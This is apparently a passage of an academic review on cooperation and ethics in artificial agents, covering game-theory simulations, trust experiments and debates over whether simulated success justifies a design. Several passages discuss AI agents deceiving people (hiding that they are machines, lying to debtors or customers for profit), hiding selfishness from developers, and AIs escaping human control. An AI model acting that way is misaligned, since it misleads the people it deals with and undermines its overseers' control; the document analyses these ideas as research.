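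*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Simon Myers and Jim Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants expected artificial advisers to give utilitarian advice, but they trusted them less than human advisers and especially distrusted advisers of either kind who argued from utilitarian principles. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more in future than with a human one.

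The two results are compatible because they concern different attitudes. Malle's participants judged a single act by a robot that had no personal connection with them. Myers and Everett's participants were considering whose moral advice to take, and people may reasonably worry that an adviser who would sacrifice one person for four might sacrifice them too. A woman can want a hospital's scheduling program to save as many lives as possible and still prefer to discuss her mother's treatment with a person who would hesitate to sacrifice one patient for several others.

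The low trust in artificial moral advisers also differs from the equal trust found in the meta-analysis, which mostly concerned whether people would rely on a partner in a task or game. People can come to trust a machine in that way if it performs well, but moral advice is harder to check, as Rini argued about machines that claim to have discovered a moral truth.

Designers therefore can't infer what people approve of from what they expect a machine to do, or infer trust from approval. A company that asked customers only what they expected its agent to do could build an agent that matched their answers perfectly but that few of them wanted.

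### Helping everyone or helping cooperators

An agent's generosity might still be worthwhile if it made people more generous to one another. Booker, Miranda and colleagues modelled this in *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) with two kinds of agents in a human population. A Samaritan agent always cooperates. A Discriminatory agent cooperates with people who cooperate and defects against people who defect, and in the main model it can always tell them apart.

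Everyone plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$. People then compare earnings and sometimes switch to another player's behaviour. A person copies someone who earns $d$ more with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

If $\beta$ is close to zero, people hardly consider earnings and copy almost at random. If it is large, they nearly always copy the more successful player and almost never the less successful one. Booker and colleagues call $\beta$ the intensity of selection and associate low values with slow-moving societies.

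Samaritans give $b$ to cooperators and defectors alike, so defecting still earns $c$ more than cooperating. What they offer is an example, because a defector who looks around for someone to copy is more likely to find a cooperator. Discriminatory agents can't set this example, since a defector only ever sees them defect. They change the payoffs instead. If $\alpha$ is the share of machines in a very large population, cooperating beats defecting by

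$$\alpha b - c$$

In simulations with 100 people, Samaritans produced more human cooperation when $\beta$ was small, and Discriminatory agents produced more when it was large. Booker and colleagues also give equations for a very large population, which let us calculate how much cooperation Samaritans sustain. The results below are for $c = 1$, with one agent in ten a Samaritan.

| $\beta$ | Chance of copying a cooperator who earns 1 point less | People who end up cooperating |
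|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

An example works only on people who will follow it even when doing so leaves them worse off. Discriminatory agents can influence other people too, but only if the agents are numerous or $b$ is large relative to $c$. If they make up a tenth of the population, $b$ must be more than ten times $c$ for cooperating to be the better choice. If $b$ is only twice $c$, they must make up more than half. Otherwise, people who copy success will still defect, and a larger $\beta$ only makes them do so sooner. The claim that fast-moving societies need Discriminatory agents is therefore true only where this condition holds.

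The case for Samaritans assumes that people copy a machine's generosity as readily as a person's. The meta-analysis partly supports this, because people took advice from machines and adapted to them as much as they did with humans. But in the American trust game, most people who saw a machine cooperate took its money. The case for Discriminatory agents assumes that the machine can tell who deserves help, but real machines will often misjudge this.

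*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) identifies other features that models of this kind usually omit. People in different societies see artificial agents differently, as the Japanese results illustrate. Machines that belong to one company may also coordinate, whereas the models treat them as independent. A fleet of Discriminatory agents could share a list of people to refuse, and every agent in the fleet would then refuse anyone listed by mistake.

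### Fair to machines and selfish to people

Machines that reward good behaviour can also have unwanted effects. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) modelled a population playing the ultimatum game. Each simulated person has a usual offer and a minimum they will accept, and imitates players who earn more. When there are no machines and players don't know what others have accepted before, both the offers and the minimums fall to zero.

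The machines try to get people to make and demand higher offers. As responders, they are more likely to accept higher offers. As proposers, they estimate the least that each person will accept and offer that amount, so people who demand more from them get more. The population can then end up in one of three states.

- People become fair to everyone.
- People become as selfish as they would be without machines.
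- People make reasonable offers that machines accept, but refuse every offer from another person.

The third state arises because people gain by demanding more from a machine that will meet the demand. Once they demand more than other people offer, they already reject one another's offers, so they lose nothing by demanding even more. Both players then get nothing in every game between two people. An engineer who measured only how people treated the machines would miss this and consider the project a success.

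Machines that take part in only a tenth of the games must also apply their threshold very strictly to bring about the first state. For each game in which a higher offer might persuade a machine to accept, a person plays nine in which it gives money away to someone who would have accepted less. If the machines accept an offer of 25% half the time, Cimpeanu and Stewart's equation implies that they must refuse more than nine out of ten offers of 20% and accept more than nine out of ten offers of 30%. Otherwise, a higher offer isn't worth its cost. Cimpeanu and Stewart report that the third state disappears if the machines' threshold is set at an even split.

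So far the people in the model don't know they are dealing with machines. Whether a machine gains by telling them depends on how they react. Suppose people usually demand at least 40% but settle for 30% from a known machine. An honest machine can then keep 70% as proposer instead of 60%. But if people offer a known machine much less than they offer each other, an honest machine has to accept low offers or refuse them and get nothing. Cimpeanu and Stewart find that machines can often get the best outcome in the ultimatum game without deception, but that in a repeated game of mutual help, deception tends to make people easier to influence.

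Experiments show why designers might be tempted to hide that an agent is a machine. Karpus and colleagues describe earlier work on repeated games in which programs learned to get people to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine. They also warn that people who can't tell who is human may begin to exploit other people as they exploit machines. This would harm everyone, including people who never deal with a deceptive agent.

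### Generosity that people don't return

The trust game shows how many points an agent would lose by copying human generosity. An agent that plays first can stop and take 30 points, or trust the other player and get 70 if that player returns the trust and nothing otherwise. Trusting earns more on average if at least 43% of people return it.

| First player | Second players who return trust | Average points from trusting |
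|---|---|---|
| A person in the United States | 75% | 53 |
| An AI in the United States | 34% | 24 |
| An AI in Japan | 56% | 39 |

An American who trusts strangers earns more than one who doesn't, but a machine that copied this behaviour in the United States would earn less than the 30 points it could have had by stopping. In Japan, the same machine would gain by trusting. A self-interested machine should therefore trust people in Japan but not in the United States.

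An impartial agent should trust people in both cases. Stopping yields a total of 60 points for the two players, being exploited yields 100, and having the trust returned yields 140. Trust is still better if the machine's points are worth nothing to anyone, because the other person gets at least 70 points instead of 30. A public library's robot could therefore reasonably accept being exploited, but a program that bargains with its owner's savings could do so only if the owner had agreed to be that generous.

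When people don't return a machine's generosity, the machine doesn't always gain by being tougher. In Karpus and colleagues' game of Chicken, a player who gives way gets 70 points if the other player does too and 20 otherwise, while a player who pushes ahead gets 100 if the other gives way and nothing otherwise. Against people who give way to machines 56% of the time, pushing ahead earns 56 points on average and giving way earns 48. If people gave way less than 40% of the time, the machine would earn more by giving way itself, so a self-interested machine should yield to people who bully it often enough, a policy its designer would not want the public to discover.

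An agent that copies human generosity should also copy the human habit of withdrawing it from anyone who exploits it. In Ruvinsky and Huhns's simulation, this habit kept the reciprocative agent's losses small. But an agent that meets a stranger only once has no history to guide it, so the designer has to decide how much of the owner's money to risk on people who may feel no guilt about taking it.

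Karpus and colleagues point out that machines trained on their own encounters with people may learn to expect little cooperation and offer little in return. For example, a shop assistant program that had dealt mostly with cheats would then treat the next customer as a likely cheat, even though that customer had done nothing wrong.

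## Whether success in a simulation is a reason to choose a design

The argument that designers should build one kind of agent because it keeps winning in simulations has four steps.

1. In the model, agents of type A outlast agents of type B.
2. The model resembles the setting where the agent will work.
3. So A would outlast B in that setting.
4. So designers should build A.

A defender of imitation could substitute Bazzan and colleagues' altruists for A, and a defender of self-interested rationality could substitute the selfish agent that beat every human-like agent in Ruvinsky and Huhns's dictator game. Both results are real, so the disagreement must be about how much they can justify.

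### What the winner had to beat

Whether a design wins a simulation depends on which types of agent the modeller included, the payoffs they faced and the scoring rule. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator lost its lead once enforcers joined the tournament. A score based on relative wealth can reward an agent for making itself poorer, as long as its rival loses more.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) describes a 2011 experiment by Clune and colleagues in artificial life, a field in which researchers let small programs copy themselves, mutate at random and compete in a digital world. The experimenters added a possible mutation that let programs help others with similar genomes, at a cost to themselves. Programs with this mutation did better than both the original programs and those that helped everybody. They could succeed only because the experimenters had made selective helping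 a possible mutation.

The result of a simulation depends as much on the simulated world as on the agents competing in it. Gudmunsen notes that artificial organisms evolve to cooperate in worlds where cooperation helps them reproduce, but not in worlds where one organism can gain only what another loses. A modeller who picks the first kind of world and finds that cooperators win has learned little about cooperation in general.

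Modellers can reduce this problem by varying the competitors and the payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Reciprocator is a more convincing winner than most because it was the most common type under nearly all the conditions they tested. But none of its opponents could win its trust in order to betray it later, as a human swindler can.

### From the model to the setting of use

Many recent simulations use language models to stand in for people. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers trust these simulations too readily. One reason is that a model can talk like a person without deciding like one. A model told to play a thrifty widow might explain her caution convincingly and then accept a price she would refuse. Many ways of deciding can produce equally plausible talk, so a plausible transcript is poor evidence that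 the simulated person would respond to a new price or law as a real one would.

Another reason is that much of what happens in a society doesn't come from conversation. The same people can produce different results under different voting rules, or on websites that show them different things. If a simulation leaves out such rules, or treats them as a neutral background, researchers may credit the agents' characters with an effect that came from the rules.

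Li and Tao count timing among these rules. Many programs make agents act one after another in a fixed order, while real people act at the same time and miss much of what others do. Timing may explain why the kin-focused hunter-gatherers in Zhou and colleagues' simulation usually survived in ordinary runs but never survived when agents had less time to talk, even though their moral instructions were the same.

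A design's success in a simulation also depends on the starting conditions. Researchers often put news straight into the agents' instructions, which assumes that everyone has noticed it. This is a particular concern for results about reputation. In Hegde and colleagues' simulation, accurate news of every gift and theft reached most of the population. Honest agents would have much less protection in a marketplace where few customers read reviews.

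Li and Tao conclude that simulations yield only "conditional implications" of their assumptions. They want researchers to change one mechanism at a time, repeat the runs with reworded instructions and different random numbers, and report the whole spread of results. Even perfect copies of people would behave misleadingly in a badly described environment, although some researchers argue that more human-like agents would solve most of the problem. Others worry that if researchers write out all the rules, the rules will fix the result and the language models will only narrate it. Li and Tao answer that researchers who leave the rules out still make assumptions, but hide them in the instructions.

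The complaint about impersonation is weaker when the simulated agent is the product. A company that sells a bargaining program built on a language model can test that program directly. But it still has to simulate the customers, and simulated customers based on how people treat one another would be too kind to the program, at least for Americans, because they exploited a trusting machine far more often than a trusting person.

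### Who does the selecting

In most evolutionary models, agents that earn more leave more copies, but in a market, developers decide which agents to release and customers decide which to keep. Yann LeCun, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The Selfish Machine*, finds the difference from biological evolution reassuring. He argues that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

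Hendrycks (2024), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects natural selection to shape AI systems anyway. He argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will weaken human control and could lead to catastrophe. "Selfish" behaviour here includes favouring one's own kind, and it doesn't require a conscious motive.

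Natural selection can act on AI products. By a standard definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires only that individuals differ, that descendants resemble their predecessors, and that some types spread faster than others. AI products can meet all three conditions. Suppose one debt-collection agent never lies to debtors, while another lies whenever nobody is likely to find out. If the lying agent collects more money, lenders will buy it and rival developers will copy it, even if none of them intended to create an agent that lies.

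The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), objects that a string of verbal arguments can't support such an extreme conclusion. He asks for a formal model of the kind biologists and economists use. Existing models of simpler agents suggest that the first step is too general. In these models, selfish types tend to win when partners rarely meet or know little about each other, and often lose otherwise.

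In reply, Hendrycks accepts that kinship and reciprocity can make altruism evolve, but doubts that they would restrain AIs far more capable than people, as Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?*. Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions for selection also cover breeding, in which people choose the survivors, and that breeding doesn't usually produce selfish animals. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become gentle as a result. Similarly, GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 outcompeted other models for resources.

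They add that fierce commercial competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The comparison with airlines is weaker for social agents. Passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives, but a customer who buys a ruthless haggling program gets a better price at someone else's expense. Buyers might therefore deliberately select for selfishness, as some breeders have selected fighting dogs for viciousness. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI system can be "domesticated" in their sense without being safe.

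Whether selfishness pays under this kind of selection depends partly on whether its victims can respond. Suppose an honest sales agent earns its owner $10 a month from each customer and loses 5% of its customers every month. The average customer then stays for 20 months and brings in $200. A deceptive agent earns $12 a month but also loses a further share $q$ of its customers, who notice the deception. It is more profitable only if

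$$\frac{12}{0.05+q} > \frac{10}{0.05}$$

which requires $q$ to be below 1%. If 3% notice each month, the average customer brings in only $150, and an owner who cares about nothing but profit will choose the honest agent. If almost nobody notices, the owner will choose the deceptive one.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent agent could work out what its developers were looking for and hide its selfishness from them. They reply that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But owners could produce that selfishness by rewarding deception they don't detect. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control, as domestic animals do when they go feral, and began copying themselves, selection might well make them selfish and dangerous.

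If developers and buyers decide which agents to copy, type A may last only because they chose it. In that case, its survival can't be their reason for choosing it. A single company has less freedom to choose, because it may go out of business if its agent keeps losing money. That gives the company a commercial reason to build A, but it doesn't make A morally better.

### From lasting to being right

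Even if A would outlast B in the setting where they will be used, the conclusion that designers should build A depends on assuming that they should build whatever lasts. That assumption is false as a general rule. A computer worm can survive for years on thousands of machines, but that is not a reason to write more worms. The argument needs a premise that connects survival with morality in particular. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between what people value and what machines ought to value.

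Joanna Bryson's work suggests one reason to choose a design that succeeds in a simulation. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), Bryson starts from the view that systems of ethics evolved together with our species and its societies. She later went further and defined ethics as the whole set of behaviours that maintains a society. On that definition, a simulation that shows which behaviours maintain a society also seems to show which behaviours are ethical.

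Bryson doesn't draw this conclusion herself. She insists that the origins of our ethics don't settle how our ethics should develop, and she adds two requirements, that a moral system should be coherent and that it should disturb existing norms as little as possible. One of her examples also shows how awkward the conclusion would be, because a designer whose standard was maintaining a society might have to build some free riders. Some yeast cells release enzymes that digest the food around them, which feeds their neighbours too, while others eat without contributing. The contributing strain makes more enzyme than the group needs and the free riders make less, so the species uses its food most efficiently when it contains both.

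The theory of morality as cooperation, associated with the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. This would explain why so many societies praise people who return favours, share fairly, stay loyal to their group and respect property. On this theory, simulating cooperation is a way to study morality itself. Even a successful thief wouldn't count as moral, because theft doesn't solve a problem of cooperation.

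But a solution to a problem of cooperation can be cruel. In Karpus and colleagues' version of Chicken, each player gets 70 points if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. A society of Reds and Blues could have one of two rules for when a Red meets a Blue. Under the first, Blues always give way. Under the second, whoever arrives later gives way, and each colour arrives first half the time.

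| Rule | Red's average | Blue's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue gives way | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Later arrival gives way | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Either rule can persist once it is common. Under the first rule, a Blue who refuses to give way gets nothing instead of 20, and a Red who also gives way out of kindness gets 70 instead of 100. Both rules prevent collisions and produce the same total. Which one a society ends up with may therefore depend on accidents of its history, and an engineer who copied the surviving rule could build a machine that treats every Blue as an inferior.

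A defender of morality as cooperation can reply that the second rule is morally better because fairness also helps people cooperate. Most people would agree that it's better, but the defender has to appeal to fairness to choose it, because survival doesn't favour either rule. A self-interested Red would prefer the first rule. An impartial agent would prefer the second if extra points matter less to those who already have many, and a principled agent would ask whether it could accept the first rule if it were a Blue.

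The winning design in a simulation can also exclude outsiders, like the digital organisms that helped only their kin. Their success helps to explain why favouritism is so common, but it doesn't justify a hospital robot that favours its manufacturer's employees.

### What a simulation can tell a designer

Simulations can still give designers good reasons to reject a design. The philanthropic agent in Ruvinsky and Huhns's dictator game lost heavily to an agent that kept its money. People are cleverer than that agent, so they would probably find the same weakness. Designers can often learn more from an agent's failure in a simulation than from its success, because one effective exploit can ruin an agent even if it survives a few simple opponents. They also have to check that real users could exploit the agent in the same way, and that its owner would mind if they did.

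Simulations can also help designers who have already decided, for moral reasons, what kind of agent they want. In the sales example, honesty becomes the more profitable policy once more than 1% of deceived customers notice each month. A designer who wants honest agents to survive in a market where only 0.2% notice could propose a public record of complaints or a fine for deception. The calculation shows how much the market would have to change for honesty to be at least as profitable as deception, though it doesn't show that honesty is right.

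Cardoso and Pereira, in *Simulation as a Method of Ethics*, want to give simulation a larger role, as a laboratory for moral philosophy. In some of their models, agents play games over many generations and can recognise one another's intentions, make commitments and apologise. Cardoso and Pereira treat the strategies that become stable as corresponding to emerging norms. They also think other people can examine a program more easily than a philosopher's thought experiments. In their view, the approach of G. E. Moore, who believed he could clear up the confusions of ethics from his study in Cambridge, has led to a stalemate between rival theories.

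They are right that a program makes assumptions easier to find. A sceptic can change one number and run the program again, or work backwards from the published results. Working backwards is enough to show that most of Ruvinsky and Huhns's dictator-game scores follow from the gifts they programmed in. But the norms that emerge in a simulation are only descriptive, and "Blues give way to Reds" could be one of them. A simulation might show that apologies help agents resume cooperation after a betrayal without showing whether the traitor deserves forgiveness.

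### Evolving a non-human point of view

Gudmunsen would use evolution to make moral agents instead of ranking the ones we already have. Humans share some biases because they share a nature, so consulting more humans won't remove a mistake that all humans make. Intelligent aliens might help us notice such a mistake, but we know of none. Artificial agents with their own values could serve as a substitute.

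If designers chose an agent's values, the agent would mostly repeat those values back to them. Gudmunsen therefore wants the values to evolve in a simulated world where the designers interfere as little as possible. The world would need varied and changing conditions, such as land, sea and weather, so that no single way of life could dominate for long. It would also need physics detailed enough for organisms to develop new abilities. If a program generated 10,000 such worlds, the designers should choose one at random, because choosing the most promising would give them too much influence over the result.

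Gudmunsen expects the organisms to evolve instincts for helping each other, and later perhaps emotions and an understanding of other minds, somewhat like those of chimpanzees. Moral concepts depend on language and have evolved only once on Earth, so designers might have to connect an organism to a language model. They would also need a program to translate real situations into the terms of the organism's world.

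The proposal doesn't depend on the argument from survival. People could examine an evolved agent's judgements as they would a stranger's and keep any that were well supported, rather than accepting them because the agent's ancestors had beaten their rivals.

It is less certain that the organisms would make moral judgements. Gudmunsen thinks cooperation would evolve in most complex worlds because game theory shows that it is advantageous. But game theory shows this only under certain conditions, and in the basic version of Spronck and Berendsen's simulated world, nearly half of all actions were thefts. Designers could discard the worlds that produced only thieves, but by Gudmunsen's own standard, doing so would reintroduce their influence.

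People might also fail to understand an agent that did have values of its own. Bryson predicts that self-learning machines would quickly evolve preferences suited to their own nature, and might end up about as similar to us as crabgrass. Gudmunsen wants some of that difference, but it would make moral discoveries even harder to tell from malfunctions. Rini already had this worry about machines that begin with human norms. Adding a language model to explain the organism's judgements in familiar moral terms wouldn't solve this problem, because people couldn't easily tell whether an explanation came from the organism or from the human writing that the model had learned from.
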